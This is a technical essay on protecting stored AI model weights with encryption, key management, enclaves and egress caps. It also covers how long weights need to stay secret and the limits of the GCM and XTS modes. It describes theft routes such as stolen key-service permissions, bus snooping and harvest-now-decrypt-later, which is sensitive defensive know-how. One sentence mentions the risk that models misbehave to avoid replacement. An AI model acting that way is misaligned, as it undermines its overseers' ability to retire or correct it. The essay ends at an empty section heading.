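# Encrypting stored AI model weights for the long term: cipher lifetimes, key management and migration

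## How stored weights are encrypted and what an attacker could keep

Model weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. Anyone who has the trained weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so developers who sell access to a model without publishing it encrypt its weight files in storage and guard the keys that let their servers decrypt them. The encryption relies on problems that nobody can solve today with a practical amount of computing. Faster computers, quantum computers or new methods of attack, some perhaps found by AI systems, could make these problems solvable while copies of the files still exist. How long the protection lasts, and whether a developer can replace it in time, depends first on what is stored and who has which key.

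The weights are an attractive target because they hold the results of nearly everything that went into the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and reproducing such a model would also require the data and the algorithms. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might infer from the weights. The developer can no longer monitor the stolen copy or limit how it is used.

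### How large the files are and where copies lie

A weight at 16-bit precision takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights fills 2 terabytes (TB). Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a model whose weights Moonshot AI has published, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. These take up about 1.4 TB, plus some overhead for scaling factors, compared with 5.6 TB at 16 bits.

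Training one model also produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models, lists 758 GB of final weights and 68 checkpoints for the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. If each checkpoint is as big as the final weights, the checkpoints total about 52 TB. The K2-Horizon developers published all of these files, but a company that trains a closed model can easily accumulate a similar amount of data that it wants to keep secret.

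Copies of the finished model then go to object storage (a cloud service that holds large files in "buckets"), to backups and to the clusters that answer users' requests. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts weights in training, which change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed clusters, with a model in service, which is a fixed file that its developer replicates across rented accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that do the computing). A server loads the weights into accelerator memory when it starts and keeps them there while the service runs.

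### The cryptography involved

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to turn readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext) and back. The standard symmetric cipher, AES, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and is fast enough to encrypt terabytes. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag, computed with the key, so that decryption fails if anyone has altered the ciphertext. For a weight file, detecting changes matters almost as much as secrecy, because a tampered model could behave differently from the one its developer tested.

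Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt. It is slow on bulk data, so systems mostly use public-key methods to deliver or agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt the data with AES. The most common public-key schemes are RSA and those built on elliptic curves. Digital signatures also use a key pair. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that it hasn't been changed since, but signing doesn't keep the message secret.

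Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so each additional bit doubles the work, and 128 bits means roughly 3.4 × 10^38 operations. A key's length can overstate its strength. For example, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key gives only about 128 bits of security, because known attacks are faster than trying every key. Since the figure depends on the attacks known today, a new one can suddenly lower it, even for data encrypted years ago.

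A sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography by using Shor's algorithm to solve the mathematical problems behind them. Grover's algorithm weakens symmetric ciphers far less. It cuts an exhaustive search for an n-bit key from about 2^n steps to about 2^(n/2), which would leave AES-256 with roughly 128 bits of security.

### From storage to an inference server

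The security guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises operators to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device designed to use keys internally without revealing them. That advice does not cover how a server turns an encrypted file into a running model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides a reference design for this process.

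In envelope encryption, the developer encrypts the weights with a random data key, then encrypts that key with a second key, called the wrapping key. The developer stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted file. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a file format that gives each tensor (roughly, each matrix of weights) its own data key, which makes 707 data keys for a model with 32 billion parameters. The wrapped keys take up about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor in the file's header, which the developer signs so that software loading the file can detect tampering.

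When an inference server starts, the host machine fetches the ciphertext and passes it into a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area whose memory even the host's operating system cannot read. The program inside has no secrets, since anyone could extract them by taking the program apart, so it has to request the data key. It connects over TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, to a key management service that has the wrapping key. It sends the service the wrapped data key and an attestation, a signed hardware report of the code the machine is running. The report includes a public key that the enclave has just generated.

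The key service checks the signature and compares the reported code with its list of approved programs. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's fresh public key and returns it, but does not release the wrapping key. In Zhu and colleagues' format, the key broker instead releases the master key that wraps all the data keys. An attacker who took over the loading software would then have a key to every file that the developer had wrapped with that master key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the same attacker would get only the data keys released to that one enclave.

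The enclave decrypts the weights with the data key and sends them to the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes recent hardware that encrypts the link between processor and GPU and the links among GPUs, and in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Jain and colleagues point out that the hardware restricts who may read the accelerator's memory but leaves the weights there in plaintext, because the model uses them on every pass and decrypting them each time would slow it too much.

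| Stage | What protects the weights or the key | Type of cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| File in storage | AES with the data key | Symmetric |
| Data key beside the file | The wrapping key | Usually symmetric, sometimes public-key |
| Connection to the key service | TLS | Public-key to set up, symmetric for the traffic |
| Proof of identity | Signature on the attestation | Public-key |
| Data key on its way to the server | The enclave's fresh public key, inside TLS | Public-key |
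| Link from processor to accelerator | Session keys | Public-key to set up, symmetric for the traffic |
| Accelerator memory | Access control | None |

The reference design from NVIDIA, the chip maker, follows the same order. In its *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds. Under its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key is released only if an approved software image is running in an approved environment on approved hardware.

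These are designs, and some developers may not run them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) described the company's version as a sketch of early research and noted that not all accelerators fully supported the technique. Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without it, and they put the added delay at 10 to 20 per cent. A server without an enclave typically identifies itself to the key service with an ordinary certificate or access token, and its operating system can read the decrypted weights. With or without an enclave, the server depends on serving keys, meaning all the keys it needs to obtain and decrypt the weights, including those it uses to prove its identity.

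### What a thief can take

An attacker could steal ciphertext alone, ciphertext and its wrapped key, a usable key, or plaintext weights from a running server. Future cryptanalysis matters only in the first two cases, because the other two thefts succeed immediately, however strong the cipher is.

An attacker who copies only an encrypted weight file must break AES to read the encrypted weights, but may still learn other things from the file. Zhu and colleagues leave the header readable so that existing software can index the file, which reveals the name and shape of every tensor and therefore much of the architecture. Their format also lets a developer encrypt only selected tensors, in which case the attacker can read the rest.

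Zhu and colleagues consider an encrypted weight file safe enough to post on a public model hub, provided the master key stays secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise allow weaker security for encrypted files than for the enclave, assuming nobody can open them without the key. But they also list the theft of encrypted weights as a risk, because an attacker could copy the ciphertext today and keep it until some way of decrypting it appears, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". This caution seems right for anything that must stay secret for a long time, because a developer can re-encrypt its own files with a better cipher but can't re-encrypt a stolen copy.

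A thief who gets the file will often get **the ciphertext with its wrapped key**, because envelope encryption stores the two together. In Zhu and colleagues' format the thief always gets both, since the wrapped keys are part of the file. The thief can then attack either the encryption of the weights or the encryption of the data key. If AES-256 protects both, the data key is no easier to attack than the weights. If the developer wrapped the data key with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could recover the key and decrypt the weights without breaking AES. An eavesdropper who recorded the data key's transmission from the key service to the server could recover it in a similar way if the TLS connection and the enclave's fresh key both relied on those schemes.

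An attacker could also decrypt stolen weights without breaking the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a later compromise of the key service, alongside advances in cryptanalysis and computing, among the events that could allow stolen ciphertext to be decrypted. For example, a thief who took the encrypted weights and their wrapped key in 2026 could decrypt them with a wrapping key that leaked in 2031, if the developer still had that wrapping key then.

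An attacker who has the ciphertext and a usable data key can readily decrypt the weights. The key is also much easier to smuggle out than the encrypted weights, because an AES-256 key is 32 bytes long. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, who can more easily notice or block the copying of terabytes. At one gigabit per second, 2 TB takes about four and a half hours to transfer.

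An attacker may not need to steal the 32-byte key or break AES to decrypt the weights. A key service lets authorized accounts use a key without holding it, so an attacker can steal those permissions instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, edits the access policy and asks the service to decrypt them.

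**Plaintext weights in use.** An attacker who can read the weights while they are decrypted for use doesn't need the keys. Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which someone outside the serving software might do this: another machine in the same data centre, another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network, and a probe attached to the hardware by someone with physical access. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss just by observing traffic between processor and GPU. Common serving software makes such attacks easier by storing weights in large contiguous blocks and reading them in a predictable order.

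Encrypted links prevent that kind of eavesdropping where operators enable them. They do not stop an attacker who can probe an accelerator's memory directly or bypass its firmware. Jain and colleagues' remedy, which scatters the weights across memory, aims only to make theft harder. Unencrypted weights can also exist away from the inference server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that when a developer trains a model outside an enclave, an unencrypted copy exists before the protected path begins. For the most dangerous models, they suggest either destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready or training inside an enclave.

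## How long weights must stay secret, compared with bulk data

A thief who has an encrypted weight file but no key must wait until somebody breaks the cipher or the key leaks. The theft is useful only if the weights are still worth reading by then. To judge whether a cipher will last long enough, a developer must therefore estimate the weights' confidentiality lifetime, meaning how long they must stay secret.

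### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, put the problem into a short inequality. X is the number of years for which data must stay secret after encryption. Y is the number of years an organisation needs to replace its cipher, and Z is the number of years until an attacker can break the current one. The data are at risk if

X + Y > Z

The last file that the organisation encrypts with the old cipher, in year Y, must stay secret until year Y + X. If someone breaks the cipher before then, in year Z, an attacker who copied the file can read it up to X + Y − Z years too early.

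The examples below assume that migration takes 5 years and that the cipher breaks in 10. Both are round numbers for illustration, and estimates vary widely. The examples also assume that the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) must stay secret for 2 years, the weights of a retired model in its developer's archive for 20 years, and medical records for 50 years, because they stay sensitive for most of a patient's life.

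| Data | X | X + Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in service | 2 | 7 | 10 | Safe, with 3 years to spare |
| Retired model in an archive | 20 | 25 | 10 | Readable up to 15 years too early |
| Medical records | 50 | 55 | 10 | Readable up to 45 years too early |

The frontier model passes narrowly. If the cipher broke in 5 years, the model would fail by 2 years, and its developer would have to finish migrating within 3 years to keep it safe. The archive and the medical records fail even if Y is zero, because both must stay secret for longer than the cipher lasts. For them, faster migration only reduces how much new data is encrypted with the old cipher.

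Y does not matter for a file that a thief has already copied. The stolen copy stays secret for Z years whatever the developer does with its own copies, so the test is whether X is greater than Z. On the assumptions above, a thief who copied the archived model today could read it in 10 years, which is 10 years before its intended secrecy ends.

The inequality covers only thefts that depend on a broken cipher, not those that use a stolen key.

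### How fast a frontier model loses its value

Two years is, if anything, an overestimate of how long a frontier model keeps its commercial value. Several companies publish the weights of capable models, and once one of these open-weight models performs as well as a stolen model, a thief has little commercial reason to decrypt the stolen weights. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long weights need to stay secret for commercial reasons.

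Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, about five months after a closed model first passed that score. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November. The uncertainty is large (the range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159), so a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means little.

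Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a lag of about three months in October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. His figures on 3 December 2026 were 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

The lag is longer for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026, Barry found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

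These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out chips and closed developers have made it harder to train a competing model on their outputs. Even if the true lag in hacking skills were double AISI's upper figure, it would be 14 months, still within two years.

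Besides open releases, better algorithms contribute to the decline by making it cheaper to train a model of a given quality from scratch. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). If the trend has held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, matching that model in November 2026 would take about one forty-fifth of the computing power. At unchanged hardware prices, that would cut its reported training cost from 78 million dollars to 1.7 million.

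Running a model of a given quality also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Over the 10 years in the example, a halving every eight months would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 33,000. An exponential trend can't be relied on for that long, but even a halving every two years would cut it by a factor of 32, and a thief who waited a decade for the cipher to break would get a model that many organisations could train themselves.

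Developers retire their own models on a similar schedule. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for exactly a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, and Claude 3 Haiku for just over two years. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the capacity for newer ones.

Models that do AI research may lose their value to a thief even sooner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for developers that expect attacks from the most capable states, argues that a frontier model's value will come increasingly from the research it does inside the company. A rival would want such a model during the months when it gives its owner a lead. Ciphertext that might become readable in the 2030s would be nearly useless to that rival, who would do better to steal a key or break into a server.

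### What keeps its value for longer

The case for a longer lifetime rests on things in the weights that don't depend on the model being the best available.

Dangerous capabilities are the most serious of these. A developer trains a model to refuse to help build a weapon, for example, but a thief can remove this safety training, as Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight models, and AISI concludes that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. Stolen weights carry much the same risk once decrypted, although the thief may keep them private.

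Decrypting an old stolen model adds little danger once a free model can do the same harm. For hacking, AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An old model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to an attacker once vendors have fixed the flaws it can find. Biology is probably different, because a method for making a pathogen keeps working and new vaccines take time to develop.

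Open-weight developers might also stop publishing their most dangerous models, or governments might forbid them to publish. The four-month lag would then be a poor guide to those models, because nobody could download an equivalent. The falling cost of training would still reduce the value of a stolen copy, but more slowly, and only for organisations able to train a model.

Weights contain some personal information. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, including any names, addresses or private code in them. A thief with the weights can search for these passages without usage limits or filters, and can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which makes memorised text easier to recognise. The personal information stays just as private when better models are released. For a general model trained mostly on public web pages,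 though, much of what a thief could extract is already public.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, can put far more sensitive material into the weights. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes, someone may be able to recover some of those notes from the weights, so the weights need protection for as long as the notes do. This model belongs with the medical records in the table above, even if it was mediocre when new.

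Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone with access to the weights can also learn some of the algorithmic innovations behind the model. The number and shapes of the layers are easy to see, for example, but the choice of training data and the order of the training steps are much harder to reconstruct. Thiergart observed that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. These secrets lose value, though, as new methods replace old ones and steadily lower training costs. A design that a competitor would pay a lot for in 2026 will probably be common knowledge or obsolete well before 2036.

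Developers may also keep old weights for a very long time. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use after the commitment was made, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to offer past models again and let researchers study them. It also cites users' attachment to particular models, the risk that models will misbehave to avoid replacement and, most speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves. Anthropic's list of model retirements still referred to this commitment in December 2026.

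Retired weights may stay in use. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process in January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying users can still access it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, though Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for future models.

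A file that must be kept for decades does not necessarily have to stay secret that long. Anthropic has undertaken to preserve the weights, and it could do so even if it published them one day. But long storage gives an attacker more time to copy the file or steal its key. It also makes losing the key a disaster, because nobody could read the archive again.

The evidence suggests that a general frontier model's weights don't need long secrecy to protect their commercial value, because a free or much cheaper equivalent will probably exist within a year or two. Vendors of post-quantum encryption commonly describe model weights as long-lived secrets. That description does fit a model fine-tuned on private records, and it may fit a model with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model matches. Developers should therefore set the secrecy lifetime, X, separately for each model. Where a developer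 can't tell what a model has memorised or what it could help someone do, the longer lifetime is the safer assumption.

### One model compared with a database

Much of the usual advice on long-term encryption is written for bulk data, such as customer databases, email archives or health records. The table compares a frontier model with a hospital's records.

| | Frontier model | Hospital records |
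|---|---|---|
| Number of secrets | One model, plus its checkpoints | One per patient, possibly millions |
| Size | Roughly 1 to 6 TB | Kilobytes for a written note, many terabytes with scans |
| Copies | Identical files in storage, backups and every serving cluster | A main database, with replicas and backups that change daily |
| Use in plaintext | The whole model, for as long as it serves users | Usually single records, when staff open them |
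| Value of partial decryption | Low until most of the model is readable | High, since each record is useful alone |
| Decay of value | Mostly within two years, with exceptions | Over decades |
| Effect of one stolen key | Usually the loss of the whole model | The loss of every record under that key, from one patient to the whole database |

The number of separately encrypted secrets matters if breaking a cipher is possible but expensive. Suppose an attack could one day recover a single AES key for 100 million dollars. No thief would spend that on one patient's file, so a hospital that encrypts each patient's records under their own key would still be fairly safe. If a developer encrypts its whole model under one data key, the same money would get a thief all the weights, which are worth far more than one patient's file, although a thief who had copied the encrypted file years earlier would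 get an old model.

Splitting the model among many keys adds little security. In Zhu and colleagues' example, breaking all 707 data keys would take 707 times as much work as breaking one, which adds fewer than 10 bits of security. An attacker could also attack the master key instead.

Partial decryption harms a model's developer less than it harms a holder of bulk data. A thief who can read a tenth of a hospital's records has harmed a tenth of its patients, but a thief with a tenth of a model's layers can't run the model. This advantage shrinks as the thief reads more. A thief with nine-tenths of the layers could probably retrain the missing ones for much less than it would cost to train the whole model.

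A deployed model differs most from bulk data in how long it stays decrypted. A hospital can keep most of its records encrypted most of the time, but every inference server keeps the entire model decrypted all day, during the one or two years when the weights are worth most.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A model's size gives its developer a defence against theft that doesn't depend on ciphers. A 2 TB file contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so sending it over an outbound connection limited to 1 megabit per second would take 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days. That is longer than the four months open-weight models have typically taken to catch up. Sending a 32-byte key over the same connection would take about a quarter of a millisecond.

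Thiergart and colleagues build on this in the Security Level 5 (SL5) draft. SL5 is the highest level in RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights. The draft places every machine with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", which here means an isolated network inside one building, not the protected memory of a single processor. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can flow out per second. Software inside the enclave can't raise this limit, so it holds even if an attacker has taken over the machines undetected. The draft also calls for monitoring outbound traffic and treats the limit as the last line of defence if monitoring fails.

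The approach works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it does not hold. As a rough estimate, a link of one megabit per second carries 125,000 bytes per second. A token (a word or piece of a word) takes up about 4 bytes of English text, so a model that generates 80 tokens per second for each user could serve about 390 users at once over that link. That might be enough for a research team. A public service with 100,000 simultaneous users would need 256 megabits per second, and at that speed a 2 TB model could be copied out in about 17 hours.

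The draft is meant for training and internal use, where less output has to leave the enclave. It suggests reducing the output further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Developers would set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and the draft leaves the exact thresholds as an open question. One possible way to choose a cap is to consider the lag behind closed models, because if stealing a model takes much longer than matching it, most of the commercial reason to steal it is gone.

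The same cap limits "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, because the hardware counts all bits, encrypted or not. Ciphertext is harder to smuggle out than readable weights. A thief who can read 16-bit weights inside the enclave could round them to 4 bits, losing some quality, and take out 0.5 TB in about 46 days. Well-encrypted data looks random and can't be compressed, so a thief who has only ciphertext must take all 2 TB.

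Copying one model over the enclave's connection at full capacity would take 185 days. A thief willing to wait 10 years for a cipher to break might accept that delay, but the transfer would crowd out normal output, and staff would soon notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity to stay hidden would need about five years.

This protection doesn't work for small files. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works together with the original model. Someone could copy out a 200-megabyte adapter over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. If a hospital trained the adapter on its patients' notes, the adapter is both the part that must stay secret longest and the easiest part to steal. A thief who also has the original model, perhaps because its developer published it, could then run the hospital's version.

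A cap also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. If a developer stores encrypted weights in an ordinary cloud bucket or an off-site backup, a thief can copy them as fast as that connection allows. Even a developer that followed the SL5 draft would have some ciphertext outside the enclave, because Thiergart and colleagues require transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Someone who stole a drive in transit would have the complete encrypted file at once. The draft calls for physical safeguards during transport, but if they failed, only the drive's encryption and the secrecy of its key would protect the weights.

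## Encrypting a weight file of several terabytes

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and with a given key it always turns the same block into the same ciphertext. If a developer encrypted a 2 TB weight file block by block, an attacker could see which of its 125 billion blocks were identical. A mode of operation is a procedure for applying the cipher to long data without this leak. The modes that matter most for stored weights are GCM, for files, and XTS, for disks. Either can fail if it is misused, even if nobody breaks AES.

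### Counter mode with a tag

Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) for NIST, the US standards institute. GCM never feeds the data itself into AES. For each message, the software picks a nonce, a value that it must use only once with that key and that is usually 96 bits long. It joins the nonce to a 32-bit counter and encrypts the result, which gives 16 bytes of keystream. It then combines these with 16 bytes of plaintext by XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For block number i:

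C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(nonce ‖ i + 1)

Decryption generates the same keystream and applies XOR again. Each block needs only its own counter value, so many processors can work on a file at once.

The tag comes from a polynomial. GCM encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value, H, and uses the ciphertext blocks X_1 to X_m as coefficients (together with the lengths and any readable data that the tag should also cover). It masks the result with the keystream block for counter value 1:

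T = (X_1·H^m ⊕ X_2·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·H) ⊕ AES_K(nonce ‖ 1)

The multiplication takes place in a finite field with 2^128 elements. Anyone who changes the ciphertext without knowing H has almost no chance of producing the matching tag.

### What a repeated nonce reveals

Suppose a developer encrypts two checkpoints, P and P′, with the same key and nonce. Both get the same keystream, which cancels out when an attacker XORs the ciphertexts:

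C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

For example, with keystream bits 1011, the plaintexts 0110 and 0111 become 1101 and 1100. The ciphertexts, like the plaintexts, differ only in the last bit. An attacker without the key therefore learns which bits of the weights changed between checkpoints.

An attacker who knows one of the plaintexts gets the other in full. This could happen to a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and encrypts the original and its own version with the same key and nonce, because anyone can download the original.

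Repeating a nonce also makes the tag unreliable for detecting changes. The two masks cancel in the same way, leaving an equation in which H is the only unknown. Dworkin warns that an attacker can probably find H and then compute valid tags for altered files. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who knows the original weights could then replace them with others of their choice, and the server would accept them. Dworkin says unique nonces are almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

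Ordinary faults can cause nonces to repeat. A machine that loses power may resume counting from an old value, or two machines may share a key and both start from zero. Dworkin's standard layout puts a 32-bit machine identifier in front of a 64-bit counter. For weights, it is simpler to generate a new data key for every file and use the piece numbers as nonces. If the job fails and restarts, it should use a new key, because encrypting changed contents under the old key and piece number would repeat a nonce.

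If a nonce repeats under AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of GCM, an attacker learns only whether two messages are identical. According to the specification from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), AES-GCM-SIV encrypts at about two-thirds of GCM's speed, because it passes over the data twice, but decrypts within 5 per cent of GCM's speed. This suits weights, which a developer encrypts once and decrypts every time a server starts.

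### GCM's limits applied to 2 TB

The 32-bit counter limits each message to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB (a GiB is 2^30 bytes). A longer message would make the counter wrap around and reuse keystream. A 2 TB file therefore needs at least 30 chunks, each with its own nonce and tag, and a 5.6 TB file needs at least 82.

Dworkin also allows at most 2^32 messages per key if the nonces are random. Two random 96-bit nonces match with probability 2^−96, and 2^32 messages make about 2^63 pairs, so the chance of any match is about 2^−33, below the standard's limit of 2^−32.

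The table applies both limits to a 2 TB file encrypted under one key. The last column assumes a 128-bit tag and uses Dworkin's estimate that an attacker's chance of forging a tag grows with the number of blocks in the message.

| Chunk size | Chunks | Chance that random nonces repeat | Chance of a forgery per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GiB, less 32 bytes | 30 | 2^−87 | 2^−96 |
| 1 GiB | 1,863 | 2^−75 | 2^−102 |
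| 1 MiB | 1.9 million | 2^−55 | 2^−112 |
| 4 KiB | 488 million | 2^−39 | 2^−120 |

All of these are safe for a single file, but a developer who reuses a key across files can exceed the message limit. The 68 checkpoints of the largest K2-Horizon model total about 52 TB. Encrypted in 4 KiB chunks, they would make 12.6 billion messages, nearly three times the limit for one key with random nonces.

Very large chunks are also awkward because a server shouldn't use any decrypted weights until it has checked the chunk's tag, so it must either hold the whole chunk in memory or read it twice. Chunks of 1 MiB are easy to hold in memory, and their nonces and tags add only about 53 MB to a 2 TB file.

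When the developer splits the file into chunks, each authentication tag covers only one chunk. If the file stores each nonce beside its chunk, an attacker could swap two chunks or delete the last one without invalidating any tag. The developer can prevent this by having each tag also cover the model's version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks.

There is also a limit on the total data under one key, because AES blocks are only 128 bits long. Counter mode never produces the same keystream block twice, whereas truly random blocks would occasionally repeat. An attacker with enough ciphertext could in principle notice the difference. For n blocks, the attacker's advantage is at most about n²/2^129. A 2 TB file has about 2^37 blocks, which gives

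(2^37)² / 2^129 = 2^−55

or roughly one chance in 36 quadrillion.

Even this overstates the danger, because distinguishing keystream from random noise is still far from reading the weights. John Preuß Mattsson, replying to a mailing-list post by Dworkin (2025), *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D*, found no published result for what fraction of a bit an attacker could recover. He used a standard entropy bound to calculate it and got about 2^−54 of a bit for the entire 2 TB file.

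Dworkin's 2007 specification suggests a limit of 2^64 blocks per key for most applications. A developer would have to encrypt the 2 TB file more than 100 million times under one key to reach it.

### Disk encryption

Many servers and laptops encrypt whole disks with XTS. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, list BitLocker, VeraCrypt, Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives among the systems that use it. A disk stores data in sectors, typically of 4 KiB, and an encrypted sector has to fit in the same space as the original. That leaves no room for a nonce or a tag, so XTS uses the position of each block instead:

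C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = AES_K′(N) · α^j

Here N is the sector number, j is the block's position within the sector, α is a fixed constant and K′ is a second key. Identical blocks in different places encrypt differently, but the same block in the same place always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who copies an encrypted disk before and after an update can therefore see which 16-byte blocks changed.

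XTS also can't detect tampering. If an attacker alters one block of ciphertext, eight 16-bit weights decrypt to random values and the disk reports no error. The attacker could also restore an old copy of a block, which would decrypt normally.

Brož and Sedláček explain that the usual threat model for disk encryption is a stolen device, where the thief sees the ciphertext once and can't return the disk. Encrypted disk images in the cloud don't fit that model, because an attacker may be able to read and modify them repeatedly. Disk encryption also doesn't protect against software on a running server, because the operating system decrypts whatever a program reads. A thief who uses a program there to copy a weight file gets plaintext.

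Volume is a smaller concern. If the inputs to AES for two different blocks happen to match, an attacker who can overwrite one block and knows the values involved can make the other decrypt to anything they like. Brož and Sedláček estimate the probability of a match as n²/2^128, which is about 2^−54 for a 2 TB file. (They print 2^−53 for 1 TiB, but their formula gives 2^−56.)

A 2025 draft of the IEEE standard for XTS would cap the data encrypted under each key pair at between 2^36 and 2^44 blocks (1 to 256 TiB). At the lowest cap, a 2 TB file would need two key pairs. Brož and Sedláček object that this would make most existing products non-compliant without making stolen disks any safer. They suggest authenticated encryption where the disk has room for tags. NIST has also decided to revise its own XTS recommendation. For weights, XTS is useful as a second layer in case a drive is lost, but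 the file needs its own authenticated encryption.

### The revision of GCM and wider blocks

NIST (2024) announced that it would revise GCM and drop tags shorter than 96 bits. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), it reported that participants at two workshops saw the 2^32-message limit as a significant problem, because it forces busy systems to change keys often. The two possible solutions are to derive a new key and nonce for each message, as the proposed schemes XAES-256-GCM and DNDK-GCM do, or to use a cipher with larger blocks.

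By June 2026 the revision still had no draft text. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST was seeking views on a wider mode called wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and a 64-bit counter. wGCM would allow 2^64 messages per key, with a chance of at most 2^−64 that random nonces repeat. The comment period closed on 31 July.

The underlying cipher would be Rijndael-256, a relative of AES with 32-byte blocks. A 2 TB file would then have about 2^36 blocks, and the collision bound would fall from 2^−55 to 2^−185. In *Advances in NIST Symmetric-Key Standards*, Sönmez Turan (2026) presented NIST's plan to add this cipher to the AES standard alongside the existing versions. Its key would be 256 bits long, as in AES-256, so the larger block would reduce the collision risk in large files but would not make the key harder to guess.

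Sönmez Turan also listed nonce misuse as a major remaining risk with GCM. NIST is developing "accordion" modes partly for this reason. An accordion encrypts a message of any length as though it were a single block, which should make it more tolerant of mistakes.

Developers storing weights have little reason to wait for any of this. GCM can already encrypt 2 TB with a very large margin, and giving each file its own key avoids most of the nonce problems that NIST is trying to solve.

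### CryptoTensors, step by step

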